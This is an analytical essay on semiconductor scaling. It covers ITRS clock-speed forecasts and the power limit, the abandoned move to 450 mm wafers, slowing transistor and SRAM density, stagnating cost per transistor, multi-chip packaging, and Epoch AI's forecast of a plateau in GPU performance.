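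To keep transistors getting faster, the roadmap targets in Kahng's slides lowered the threshold voltage from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.003 volts in 2013. But leakage current per micron would rise a thousandfold by 2016. The ratio of a transistor's current when on to its current when off would fall from about 90,000 in 2001 to about 150 in 2016. On a chip with hundreds of millions of these transistors, the idle ones would have produced a great deal of heat.

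Kahng also showed a more pessimistic path, in which designers found no further innovations beyond smaller transistors. Clock speed would double every four years until 2005 and every six years after that. Starting from 1.7 GHz in 2001, this gives about 6 GHz in 2010, nearly twice the speed of the Core i7. Even this path depended on smaller transistors continuing to deliver higher speeds, which they could do only as long as the heat could be removed.

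The 2005 edition still projected that clock speeds would grow 17% a year through 2022. The 2007 edition cut this to about 8% and, for the first time, added a limit on total power to the frequency model. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2011) explains that processor power had levelled off at about 120 watts because of packaging and cooling costs and the need for reliability. The revised model therefore held power constant, restarted from 4.7 GHz in 2007 and allowed growth of at most 1.25x per generation. The third column of the table projects that maximum growth rate forward, assuming three-year generations.

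| Year | 2001 roadmap | Model restarted in 2007 | Leading Intel desktop chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 GHz | | 2.0 GHz |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 4.7 GHz | 3.0 GHz |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 5.9 GHz | 3.3 GHz |
| 2013 | 19.3 GHz | 7.3 GHz | 3.5 GHz |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 9.2 GHz | 4.0 GHz |

Part of the gap in 2007 depends on which chip is compared, since IBM sold a server processor that year that ran at 4.7 GHz. The roadmap's growth rate was still too high, and by 2011 its engineers had cut it again, to about 4% a year. They took at least three years after the stall to add the stall's main cause to the model.

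The 2011 chapter also gives a slightly flattering account of this history. It lists the heat limits of affordable packaging among the reasons for a slowdown "noted in the 2001 ITRS". The 2001 edition discussed those limits but didn't include them in its list of reasons why clock speeds would slow.

### Targets and forecasts

The roadmap existed mainly to set targets for the industry to prepare for, rather than to forecast what would probably happen, so its figures could be ones the industry was unlikely to reach. Kahng described it as a set of requirements for the industry's suppliers, and listed "Requirement" versus "Prediction" among the tensions within it. Engineers used the term "red brick" for a requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet. The roadmap also included a caution that such figures were not necessarily on the way to being implemented.

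Planning for an unlikely target can be sensible. Suppose an equipment supplier thinks there is a one-in-five chance that chip makers will reach the roadmap's figure. If being unprepared would cost the supplier more than five times as much as preparing, it should prepare. An outsider can therefore infer very little from the supplier's spending about how likely the figure is.

Sebastian Nickel, who compared successive editions of the roadmap for a research project, wrote to industry insiders about the 2007 revisions. He asked whether the earlier editions had failed to predict the stall or had kept ambitious targets until missing them became inevitable. Most of the replies dealt only with the physics. Only Dennard took up the question. He said he couldn't comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", but added, "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." He thought Texas Instruments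 had quit too early.

One cautious reply isn't enough to show what hundreds of contributors believed, but Dennard's remark does fit the industry's experience. The 1999 roadmap contained a warning that a "Red Brick Wall" could block further shrinking by 2005, and the 2001 edition moved the date up to 2003. Transistors kept shrinking past both dates, helped by the new insulator, so a company that left the business because of the warning would have left too soon.

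The defence works less well for the clock speed figures. Targets help the industry coordinate only if they can all be met at once, and no chip could meet the roadmap's targets for clock speed, leakage current and power together. The inconsistency mattered because other groups relied on the clock speed figures. ITRS acknowledged that engineers had read past clock speed trends as requirements for future transistors, and that this led to leaky devices with very thin insulation. The leakage made the power problem worse.

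Gelsinger can't use this defence, since he wrote that his figures were "boldly predicted". For people outside the industry, a roadmap figure is good evidence of what companies are preparing for. Before treating it as a forecast, they would need to check whether the model behind it includes a limit on power. This roadmap's model did not include one until 2007.

### More processors instead of faster ones

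Chip designers responded to the stall by putting several complete processors, called cores, on one chip. Gelsinger had proposed this in 2001, based on an observation by his Intel colleague Fred Pollack. A new processor design typically took up twice the area of its predecessor on the same manufacturing technology, but performed only 1.4 times as well. Two copies of the older design would fit in the same area as the new one and nearly double performance on work that divides easily, such as processing many separate transactions. The Register noted that IBM and Sun Microsystems were already designing chips this way. Intel's first dual-core desktop chips followed in 2005, and the Core i7-980X of 2010 had six cores.

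The power formula shows why multiple cores were attractive. In an ITRS example, two cores run at half the clock speed and half the voltage of a single core. Each uses ½ × (½)² = ⅛ of the original power, so the pair does the same work for a quarter of the power if the software can split the work evenly.

But most of that saving comes from the lower voltage, and leakage limits how far the voltage can fall. If designers can lower it by only 15%, the two cores together use 0.85², or 72%, of the original power. Using several cores therefore eased the power constraint but did not remove it. The National Research Council expected chips with many cores to reach their own power limit within a few years.

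ITRS also had to lower its forecasts for core counts. In 2001 it projected that the number of cores per chip would double with every generation. By 2011 it had reduced the projected growth to 1.4x per generation, citing the power limit and the difficulty of finding enough parallel work for the cores.

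## Why did silicon wafers stop growing at 300 millimetres?

Wafers stopped growing at 300 mm because the companies that would have had to pay for the next size never agreed that it was worth the money. Engineers could have continued the trend, unlike the rise in clock speeds, which heat stopped regardless of what chip makers wanted. *450 mm Silicon* (Watanabe and Kramer, 2006) reports that the industry saw its first 450 mm wafer at a trade show in 2006, but twenty years later 300 mm is still the largest size in volume production.

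### From one inch to 300 millimetres

Many of the tools in a chip factory process a whole wafer at a time, so a larger wafer yields more chips for a small increase in cost. *Understanding the Effects of Larger Wafers on the Global Semiconductor Equipment Supply* (George, 2009), an MIT master's thesis, lists the sizes the industry has used: one, two, three, four and five inches, then 150, 200 and 300 mm. One-inch wafers date from around 1960 and 150 mm wafers from the early 1980s. Production on 200 mm wafers began in 1993 and on 300 mm wafers around 2001.

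The diameter therefore grew about twelvefold in four decades, or 6% a year. Each step multiplied the wafer's area by between 1.4 and 4, with an average of about 2. The steps became less frequent because each one cost more than the last. According to George, a tool that handled wafers the size of a quarter needed little change to handle ones the size of a silver dollar, but new technical problems appeared at 150 and 200 mm.

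New wafer sizes also took years to spread. Wafers of 300 mm did not account for more silicon area than any other size until 2008, about seven years after their introduction, according to I-Connect007's *Number of 300mm IC Wafer Fabs Expected to Reach 100 in 2016* (2016).

### A date that kept moving

Moore's forecast of 57-inch wafers was a joke, but the industry's serious forecasts were also too high. A 1992 American roadmap, reproduced in the National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps*, listed wafers of 200 or 400 mm for 1998. The international roadmap then turned to 450 mm. A table in ITRS's *Front End Processes* (2001) based this size on "historical trends", which suggested that the next wafer should have about twice the area of the current one. According to the same table, the usual methods of growing and slicing silicon crystals might not be economical beyond 300 mm.

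Two years later, ITRS's *Front End Processes* (2003) forecast production in 2011 and calculated that wafer makers would have to start development eight years earlier, which meant immediately. In 2004 the roadmap's chairman, Paolo Gargini of Intel, presented a timetable with production in 2012. The trade magazine EPP Europe (2004) reported that he also expected 675 mm wafers in 2019, and wondered whether he was joking. This report is a second-hand account of a manager's remarks, so it is weaker evidence of the industry's plans than the 450 mm dates. The 675 mm figure also required no new analysis, since it is 1.5 times 450, just as 450 is 1.5 times 300.

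The target dates for 450mm wafers kept slipping. Intel, Samsung and TSMC (a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms) later called for volume production by 2018, according to a Semiconductor Engineering article from around 2014. By 2014 or so, the analyst Dan Hutcheson expected it between 2020 and 2025, and *The Macroeconomics of 450mm Wafers* (Mulay) reported a delay to 2020. In January 2017 Hutcheson said the project was "probably dead for another five to 10 years" (McGrath, 2017, *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon*).

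| Forecast made | 450 mm production expected | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2011 | 8 |
| 2004 | 2012 | 8 |
| 2005 | 2012 | 7 |
| Early 2010s | 2018 | 5 to 8 |
| About 2014 | 2020 to 2025 | 6 to 11 |
| 2017 | Not before 2022 to 2027 | 5 to 10 |

Between 2003 and 2017, the expected production date moved back by at least 11 years, so it came hardly any closer. Roadmap dates, like roadmap clock speeds, are partly targets and can slip once or twice for ordinary reasons, but a date that keeps moving back about as fast as time passes suggests that nobody has committed to it.

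The short lead time was another warning sign. Gargini said that the change to 300 mm had taken seven years of definitions and pilot production before the wafers were close to mainstream use. In 2009 the roadmap still scheduled 450 mm for 2012, less than half that time away, though George found the industry divided over whether to make the change at all.

### What a larger crystal would have required

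Wafer makers slice wafers from a single large crystal, which they pull slowly out of molten silicon. Watanabe and Kramer estimated that a crystal for 450 mm wafers would be 215 cm long, weigh 800 kg and occupy the equipment for five to eight days. The crystal normally hangs from a thin neck of silicon, but a neck 3 mm across can hold only about 144 kg. A Japanese research project had already grown a 400 mm crystal by adding a second, wider section below the neck and gripping it with a clamp.

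Large wafers also bend under their own weight. The sag grows with the fourth power of the radius and shrinks with the square of the thickness. A 300 mm wafer is 0.775 mm thick and sags 0.136 mm when supported at its edge, while a 450 mm wafer of the same thickness would sag 0.687 mm. A 450 mm wafer would have to be 1.74 mm thick to sag as little as the 300 mm one, which Watanabe and Kramer considered too heavy and expensive. They proposed a thickness of 0.825 mm and handling equipment that could tolerate the extra sag.

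They concluded that growing 450 mm crystals was possible and that the main open question was economic.

### How much would a larger wafer save?

A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm wafer, and chip makers hoped it would cut the cost of each chip by about 30%. The estimate came from ISMI, a manufacturing research group within the chip makers' consortium SEMATECH. George breaks the estimate down as follows.

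| Type of cost | Share of 300 mm cost | Rise in cost per wafer | Change in cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 50% | 1.3x | −45% |
| Utilities and maintenance | 19% | 1.3x | −45% |
| Blank wafer | 7% | 5.5x | +135% |
| Labour and other materials | 24% | 1.3x | −45% |
| Total | 100% | 1.6x | −32% |

ISMI assumed that the larger wafer would yield 2.3 times as many chips, slightly more than the ratio of the areas, because a larger wafer loses a smaller share of its surface at the edge. In its estimate, only the blank wafer becomes more expensive per chip. All other costs per wafer rise by 30%, which assumes that every tool could process the larger wafer almost as easily as the smaller one.

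That assumption fails for lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern. A lithography scanner exposes one small rectangle at a time. With the 25 by 32 mm rectangles that ITRS described in 2001, a 300 mm wafer needs about 88 exposures and a 450 mm wafer about 199, ignoring losses at the rim. Larger wafers save a little time because the scanner loads and aligns fewer of them, but the exposure time per chip stays the same. ASML, the leading scanner maker, told TSMC that larger wafers would save nothing on its machines.

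A simple model shows how much this matters. Let the cost of a finished 300 mm wafer be 1, and let s be the share of that cost that grows in proportion to area. On a 450 mm wafer this part costs 2.25s. The other costs arise once per wafer, and they increase by a factor m because the tools are larger. Dividing the total by 2.25 gives the cost per unit of area, relative to 300 mm:

relative cost = s + (1 − s) · m / 2.25.

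The table gives the resulting savings. The values of s are illustrative, as are those of m, except that 1.3 matches ISMI's assumption.

| Share proportional to area (s) | Saving if m = 1.3 | Saving if m = 1.6 | Saving if m = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 29% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 14% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 13% | 9% | 3% |

If m is 1.3, s must be about 0.3 to achieve the promised 30% saving. If s is 0.7 instead, less than half of that saving remains. When m reaches 2.25, there is no saving for any value of s.

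ISMI calculated its 30% differently. It set s to zero, which would give a saving of 42%, and then subtracted about 12 points for the high price of blank wafers. Any cost that grows with area, such as scanner time, would reduce the saving further. If such costs made up a fifth of the total, the saving would be about 21%.

Later chips probably increased s. As features shrank, manufacturers had to print some layers in several passes, each of which exposes the whole wafer again. The extra passes also add steps that cost the same for any wafer size, so s rises only if lithography costs grow faster than all other costs. If they do, larger wafers become less attractive with each year of delay.

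### Why the toolmakers resisted

The companies that build chip-making tools remembered how expensive the change to 300 mm had been. Chip makers had carried most of the cost of earlier changes, but for 300 mm the toolmakers agreed to pay for developing the tools, while the chip makers paid for testing them. The research firm VLSI Research put the development cost at $11.6 billion, compared with $1.3 billion for 200 mm.

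Mistakes and bad luck account for part of the increase. The industry couldn't agree whether a box of wafers should hold 25 or 13, so toolmakers had to support both. A full box of 300 mm wafers was too heavy for people to carry safely, and the planners discovered late that they needed automated transport. Then the Asian financial crisis of 1997 led chip makers to postpone orders. By the time they were ready to buy, the first tools were out of date and the toolmakers had to redesign them. The dot-com crash came soon after. George judged that some toolmakers were only starting to see a return in 2009, well over a decade after they began investing.

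Another ninefold increase would have taken the cost of developing 450 mm wafers above $100 billion. George rejects this figure because it extrapolates from only two points and the 300 mm project had unusual problems. But even another $11.6 billion would have been hard to recover. If 450 mm wafers saved 30%, they would have had to replace production that cost $39 billion on 300 mm wafers before the savings covered development. At 13%, the figure would have been about $89 billion.

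The toolmakers would also have received little of that saving. If a tool costs 1.3 times as much and produces 2.3 times as many chips, a chip maker can spend about 45% less on equipment for the same output, which reduces the toolmakers' revenue by the same share. Chip output would have to rise about 1.8-fold to restore their sales, before they recovered any development costs. The large chip makers argued that cheaper chips would stimulate this growth.

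George compares the toolmakers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people do better if both cooperate, but each gains by betraying the other. The toolmakers as a group were better off staying at 300 mm, but one that secretly prepared for 450 mm could take its rivals' customers if the change went ahead. The comparison is inexact because in a true prisoner's dilemma each person gains by betrayal whatever the other does. A factory needs a complete set of tools, so a company that developed 450 mm tools while most others did not would have nobody to sell them to. Each toolmaker therefore had reason to stay at 300 mm as long as it expected the rest to stay too.

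George nevertheless thought the change was inevitable and would eventually benefit the toolmakers by driving the weaker ones out of business. His model calculated the effects on suppliers under different scenarios, but it took demand as an input, so it could not be used to predict whether enough chip makers would place orders.

### How TSMC withdrew

Only a few chip makers could afford a 450 mm factory, so the project depended on Intel, TSMC and Samsung. They formed a research programme, the Global 450 Consortium, with IBM, GlobalFoundries and a New York state university. Intel spent a couple of billion dollars on its own preparations, according to Chiang Shang-yi, then TSMC's head of research and development, in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022).

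In Chiang's view, larger wafers were "a game for the big guy to take advantage on the small guy". Once the leading companies adopt a new size, toolmakers stop offering their best equipment for the old one, so smaller chip makers that can't afford the new factories fall behind. TSMC had pushed hard for 300 mm when its main competitors were smaller, and the policy had worked well.

By 2013 TSMC's competitors were Intel and Samsung, both larger companies. That spring Chiang gave TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, an example. TSMC had 6,000 research engineers, and Chiang guessed that Intel had 8,000. If a 450 mm project took 3,000 from each, TSMC would have 3,000 left to improve its chips and Intel would have 5,000. TSMC's research staff available for that work would fall from 75% of Intel's to 60%.

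Chiang then sounded out the toolmakers. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research all opposed 450 mm, and Tokyo Electron refused to see him. After at least ten internal meetings, Chang decided to withdraw. In July 2013 ASML brought the three chip makers together at a trade show in San Francisco. Intel's manufacturing chief asked everyone to contribute, Samsung's representatives said nothing, and Chiang announced that TSMC's priority was advanced technology. By his account, the Intel executive walked out, and the next day Intel declared the same priority.

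The project took longer to end than Chiang remembers. Around 2014, when Semiconductor Engineering wrote about it, Intel executives still scheduled 450 mm for the second half of the decade, although the company's manufacturing chief admitted, "We can't do it alone." LaPedus, Sperling and Derbyshire reported in *What Happened To 450mm?* that every major toolmaker and every major contract chip maker except Intel had stepped back to reassess. The consortium continued until the end of 2016, when its members decided against a second phase.

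### Cost or competition?

van Gerven, in *TSMC pulled the plug on 450-mm wafers for fear of Intel*, concludes from Chiang's account that competition killed the project and costs did not. He also connects the 2013 meeting to ASML's decision to stop developing 450 mm scanners. Chiang was in the room, and few others have described these discussions publicly. His account also gives a reason to distrust what TSMC said at the time. Morris Chang, the founder, worried that an outright refusal would make the company look short-sighted, so he presented the decision as a matter of priorities.

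But the two explanations are hard to separate. Chiang's argument was also about resources, because engineers assigned to larger wafers couldn't work on smaller transistors. A project that needs 3,000 engineers regardless of company size hurts the smaller company more. If the toolmakers had been willing to do most of the work, as they were for 300 mm, TSMC would have had less to fear from joining. Semiconductor Engineering reported that TSMC lost enthusiasm partly because it discovered that the toolmakers would not pay for all the research.

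Later events favour the cost explanation. By 2022 Chiang thought Intel had fallen slightly behind TSMC in technology, and TSMC has since become the larger company by revenue. If larger wafers were mainly a way for the biggest firm to gain an advantage over its rivals, TSMC should now want them, but it has not revived the project. Perhaps toolmakers had by then lost so much of their 450 mm work that restarting would be too expensive, which would also be a matter of cost.

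The competitive motive probably explains why the project collapsed in 2013 rather than some years later. If savings had been near the promised 30% and toolmakers had been willing to invest, another sponsor might have appeared. Chiang's account also weakens the evidence for those savings, because a company that expected larger wafers to drive out its rivals had reason to support the larger size even if it saved little.

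### More factories, and rectangular panels

Chip makers expanded production by building more 300 mm factories, and I-Connect007 counted 95 in production at the end of 2015. Manufacturers also put more circuits on each wafer by moving to the next process node. The new process was more complicated and needed more equipment, so a factory that could start 100,000 wafers a month might manage only 80,000 to 90,000 after the move. If each chip took up half its former area, 80,000 wafers would still hold 1.6 times as many chips as the original 100,000.

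Hutcheson's window of 2020 to 2025 has passed without 450 mm production. Larger formats have instead made progress in packaging, where manufacturers mount finished chips and connect them to the rest of a device. In 2009 Chiang started a programme at TSMC to place a processor and its memory side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board. His team's simulations indicated that graphics processors lost about 30% of their speed and 60% of their power to the long connections on ordinary boards. The first version had one customer, who ordered 50 wafers a month. A cheaper second version won Apple as a customer, and Chiang told the Computer History Museum that AI chips could now take full advantage of the technology.

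Interposers for large AI processors are much bigger than a single chip, and big rectangles fit badly on a round wafer. A 300 mm wafer has room for only seven 80 mm squares, which leaves more than a third of it unused. A 510 by 515 mm rectangular panel, one of the sizes used for packaging, has room for 36. The panel has 3.7 times the wafer's area but holds about five times as many squares, ignoring gaps and margins.

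In panel-level packaging, manufacturers use such panels in place of round wafers. This avoids the problems of 450 mm silicon because a panel can be made of glass or plastic laminate, which doesn't require growing an 800 kg crystal. The wiring is also coarse by chip-making standards; Chiang's first interposers used manufacturing technology three generations old. TSMC and several packaging companies have been developing panels for large AI processors, but in different sizes. Toolmakers could therefore have to support several standards again, as they did with the boxes for 300 mm wafers.

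Panels do not continue the trend in wafer diameter, because the processors and memory chips placed on them still come from wafers of 300 mm or less. A larger panel lowers the cost of connecting those chips but adds no transistors. A chart that plotted wafers and panels on one line would show growth resuming, even though transistors would cost as much to make as before.

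## Are transistor counts still growing, and what no longer grows with them?

Transistor counts are still growing, but mostly because manufacturers now join several chips in one package. The largest single chips gain transistors more slowly than they used to, memory cells have almost stopped shrinking, and the cost of a transistor has barely fallen since about 2020. People use the name Moore's law for several of these quantities, so whether the law still holds depends on which one they mean.

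### What Moore claimed in 1965 and 1975

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) argued that, at any time, some number of components per circuit gives the lowest cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also makes a defect that ruins the circuit more likely. Moore put the lowest-cost number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to roughly double every year, reaching about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975. He expected the cost per component to fall by 90% in the first five years. According to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*, he drew the trend line through just five points.

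Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth since 1959 into its sources and asked how long each could last.

| Source of growth | Contribution, 1959–1975 | Moore's outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20x | No change expected |
| Finer lines | 32x | No change expected |
| Cleverer circuits and layouts | about 100x | At most another 4x |

By then, designers had filled most of the empty space between components, so the largest source of growth was nearly exhausted. Moore predicted that the count would double only every two years by the end of the decade. His figures roughly imply this, because larger chips and finer lines together had multiplied the count by 640 in 16 years, a doubling every 21 months. A forecaster who extrapolated only the total count would have missed the slowdown.

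The often-quoted doubling time of 18 months refers to computer performance rather than transistor counts. In The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, Moore attributes it to his Intel colleague Dave House, who reasoned that chips would have twice as many transistors every two years and that each transistor would also be faster. The second assumption failed when clock speeds stalled.

### Transistors per chip and per square millimetre

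A chip can gain transistors by becoming denser or larger. Burg and Ausubel found that from the early 1970s the transistor count on Intel's chips doubled every 25 months, while density doubled every 33 months. Chip area doubled every 8.3 years. Density therefore contributed 0.36 of the 0.48 doublings a year in transistor count, and larger chips contributed the other 0.12, about a quarter of the growth.

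The largest chips can no longer grow in area. A chip normally can't be larger than a lithography scanner's exposure field, which is about 800 square millimetres. Liu and Wong, who both held senior positions at TSMC, point out in *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU* that GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI computation, have reached this limit. Nvidia's Ampere GPU of 2020 has 54 billion transistors, and its Hopper GPU of 2022 has 80 billion on essentially the same area.

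Nvidia then put two full-sized chips in each package. Its Blackwell GPU of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, or 104 billion per chip. From 2020 to 2024, the count per chip grew at a rate of one doubling every 4.2 years, and the count per package at one every 2.1 years. Nvidia says Blackwell's 2026 successor, Rubin, has 336 billion transistors, so the count per package is still growing at close to Moore's 1975 rate.

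With the area fixed, further growth in transistors per chip depends on density. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* cites estimates by the analysis firm TechInsights that the newest logic circuits have 313 million transistors per square millimetre at TSMC, 238 million at Intel and 231 million at Samsung. These figures depend heavily on the assumed mix of circuits. At TSMC's density, each transistor takes up a square about 57 nanometres on a side, although the process is called 2 nm. Transistors are still far larger than atoms, but heat and leakage would cause problems before they shrank to that size.

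Chip density no longer doubles with each generation. TSMC claims that its 2 nm process is just over 15% denser than the previous node (Lapedus, *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*). With one such step every three years, density would take about 15 years to double. Intel claims a gain of over 30% for its latest process (van Gerven, 2025, *Intel publishes 18A PPA improvements*).

A steady doubling time may also be the wrong way to describe growth in transistor density. When Burg and Ausubel fitted exponential growth to the density of Intel's chips, with one change of rate around 1973, every data point since 1999 lay above the fitted line. S-curves fitted better, even after a statistical penalty for their extra parameters. Another S-curve, drawn through the midpoints of their six waves of growth, suggested that density would level off after one or possibly two more waves.

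They call that last step speculative, and six points are very few for estimating a ceiling. One of the remaining waves has probably already arrived, because they put the ceiling of the last wave in their data at about 10 million transistors per square millimetre, and Hopper averages about 100 million. But Hopper is a GPU made by TSMC, while their data come from Intel processors up to 2013, so the comparison is loose.

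### Memory cells that barely shrink

Processors keep the data they are working on in SRAM, a fast memory on the same chip. An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four of them form a pair of circuits that keep each other's output steady, and the other two connect the cell to its wires. The pair is stable only if its transistors match closely, which becomes harder as they approach atomic dimensions. *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that logic circuits tolerate mismatches better because each stage restores the signal.

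TSMC's densest SRAM cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres in both its 5 nm process and a version of its 3 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A*. TSMC's own technical paper gives the same size for its 2 nm process, and is better evidence than Van Gerven's report of a smaller 2 nm cell of 0.0175 square micrometres.

TSMC still fit 10% more memory into each square millimetre, for a total of 38.1 megabits, by shrinking the circuits around the cells. The cells now fill roughly four-fifths of the area, so this method can increase density by at most about another quarter. IEEE Spectrum (2025) reports that Intel reached the same density with a gain of up to 23%, though Intel started with larger cells.

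SRAM increasingly holds back the density of the whole chip. Let s be the share of the area occupied by memory that doesn't shrink, and k the density gain in everything else. Then

gain for the whole chip = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

If memory takes up half the chip and doesn't shrink, doubling the logic density raises the chip's overall density by only a third. Even if the logic shrank to nothing, overall density would only double.

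Engineers might get round this limit by building upwards. *A Process-Aware Hybrid Si/IGO Monolithic-3D 6T SRAM with BEOL Pass-Gates* (2026) proposes moving each memory cell's two connecting transistors into the wiring layers above the silicon, which frees space below. The design has so far been tested only in simulation, using a transistor model calibrated to experiments.

DRAM, a computer's main memory, stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, which must be large enough to hold a charge that can be read. Manufacturers can make the capacitor narrower if they also make it taller, but etching deep, narrow shapes is expensive. *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025) concludes that smaller cells are still feasible but no longer cheaper, and that DRAM costs have stagnated for about 15 years. Dayo and colleagues see no roadmap that would significantly cut the cost per byte of either DRAM or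 SRAM within five years. Recent shortages have also raised memory prices.

Manufacturers also stack DRAM chips in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor in AI packages. *Towards Memory Specialization* predicts that these stacks will stop growing at 20 chips because of the cost and complexity of packaging. Stacking fits more data in the same area but uses just as much silicon per byte.

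Forecasters can also overestimate how much memory will limit growth. According to a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, had grown 30-fold in 20 years while processor speed had grown 90,000-fold. In one scenario in the essay, developers would let the time spent on memory transfers no more than double, and training compute could grow only threefold by 2030. Yet the largest training runs of 2025 had already used more than ten times as much computation as GPT-4. The essay also listed possible ways around the limit, including stacked memory and algorithms that fetch data less often.

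### What a transistor costs

The cost of a transistor is the price of a finished wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. *Defying Moore*, an article on chip economics, compares several process nodes with 12 nm.

| Node | Wafer price | Area of a circuit | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 nm | 1.69 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 5 nm | 2.11 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
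| 3 nm | 2.62 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

Between 5 nm and 3 nm, the wafer price rose 24% and the cost per transistor fell only 4%. This implies about 29% more transistors per wafer, although 57% more would fit based on the area column. The gap may exist because the estimates draw on more than one source. Memory that didn't shrink would also produce a gap.

The table doesn't include 2 nm. If wafer prices rose by another 24% and chip density by 15%, each transistor would cost about 8% more than at 3 nm. A chip maker might still choose the new process for its lower power use, but no longer to save money.

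Asterisk, however, reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling at the 28 nm node in 2011 and has risen since, based on figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies. Both sets of figures are estimates, and they differ for the 2010s, but both show that the old rate of decline is over. At the 39% annual decline that Farmer and Lafond measured, costs would have fallen by more than 90% in the roughly five years between the 12 nm and 3 nm nodes, while even the more favourable estimate shows them only halving.

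Better transistors also add less speed than they once did. *Defying Moore* models how much faster an AI chip of about 800 square millimetres would run if its maker moved the same design from 12 nm to 3 nm. Arithmetic would speed up 14.5-fold. The model assumes no gain in memory bandwidth, because faster memory can be attached to chips made on any node. For language models, it assigns 64% of the original running time to arithmetic, 26% to memory bandwidth and 10% to other delays. If those delays improve 2.6-fold, the overall gain is

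1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9.

Three node generations would traditionally have given a factor of eight. Real chips have improved more than 2.9-fold because they also gained faster memory and more specialised circuits. Tests on an earlier pair of Nvidia GPUs suggest that, if anything, the model slightly overestimates gains. It predicted a 2.3-fold gain for one language model, and the measured gain was 2.1-fold.

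### Joining several chips in one package

Moore suggested in 1965 that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller, separately packaged parts. TSMC does something similar with the interposers that Chiang's team developed. Liu and Wong report that an interposer can hold six fields' worth of processor chips and a dozen stacks of memory. They forecast a GPU with more than a trillion transistors within a decade.

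Most of that growth would come from adding chips. A trillion transistors is 12.5 times as many as Hopper has, so with six full-sized chips, density would only have to roughly double. Adding chips in this way is also why Intel counts packaging as a contribution to Moore's law.

Splitting a processor into smaller chips can also save money. If defects occur at random, the share of chips without defects is e^(−D·A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area in square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 45% of 800-square-millimetre chips would have no defects, compared with 67% of chips half that size. Manufacturers can test the small chips and join only the good ones. Nvidia's GPUs gain little from this because each of their chips is already as large as possible. The GPUs also use twice as much silicon as a single chip, so the cost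 per transistor does not fall.

Moving data between chips uses much more energy than moving it within one. Dayo and colleagues put the energy needed to send one bit within a chip at about 5 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule). This rises to about 600 femtojoules for the densest bonds between stacked chips, 2,000 for the tiny solder bumps used with HBM, and 10,000 for memory on a circuit board. A package with two chips can therefore have twice the transistors without delivering twice the useful speed.

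Cerebras avoided the field limit by leaving neighbouring circuits connected on an uncut wafer. The resulting processor had 1.2 trillion transistors, according to Burg and Ausubel. The processor came several years before Liu and Wong made their forecast, so the date of the first trillion-transistor processor depends on what counts as a chip.

### Epoch AI's model of GPU performance

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that GPUs of the current type will stop improving between 2027 and 2035. The model uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Its developers began with 21 features and kept two, the number of processor cores and the process size in nanometres, which together account for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of performance:

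log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 · log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 · log₁₀(process size).

In the data, the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and process size halved every 4.8 years. Epoch AI extended both trends until each reached a limit. In its model, process size stops shrinking between about 0.7 nm, close to the size of a silicon atom, and 3 nm. After that, designers can add cores only by using fewer transistors in each, until the cores are too small to work well. Across a thousand simulations with varying limits, the median date was 2030 for the end of shrinking and 2033 for the final performance plateau. Performance levelled off between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, excluding the special circuits that AI programs use for lower-precision arithmetic.

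The dates depend heavily on the assumed minimum size. At the historical rate, shrinking from 3 nm to 0.7 nm takes ten years, longer than the forecast window. It's also doubtful whether an atomic limit applies to process size, because the number is now only a label. Epoch AI acknowledged this but found that process size had closely followed real transistor dimensions in the past.

GPUs have already passed the lower end of the predicted ceiling. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming GPU released in January 2025, has 21,760 cores that each perform two operations per clock cycle at up to 2.41 GHz, which gives 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Epoch AI's formula gives about 6 × 10¹³ for this chip. The model omits clock speed because it had risen little, but the RTX 5090's clock speed is about 40% higher than that of Nvidia's leading gaming GPU of 2020. AMD's MI300X reached 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2023 by stacking and joining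 several chips, which the model explicitly excludes.

The predicted window for a plateau begins in 2027, so it is too early to judge the prediction. The RTX 5090 is only 27% faster than its 2022 predecessor, a much slower gain than the historical doubling every 2.7 years. But Nvidia made both chips with the same generation of manufacturing technology, and one comparison is too little evidence of a plateau.

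### An optimistic forecast, graded four years later

Epoch AI also cites a 2021 essay arguing that transistor density could still improve 20-fold to 100-fold. The essay noted that density had grown exponentially for half a century despite repeated warnings that the trend would end. The industry's roadmap implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, about 20 times the density of GPUs in 2021. Stacking could add more. If both failed, buyers could still spend more. At $20,000 each, 100,000 leading-edge wafers would cost $2 billion.

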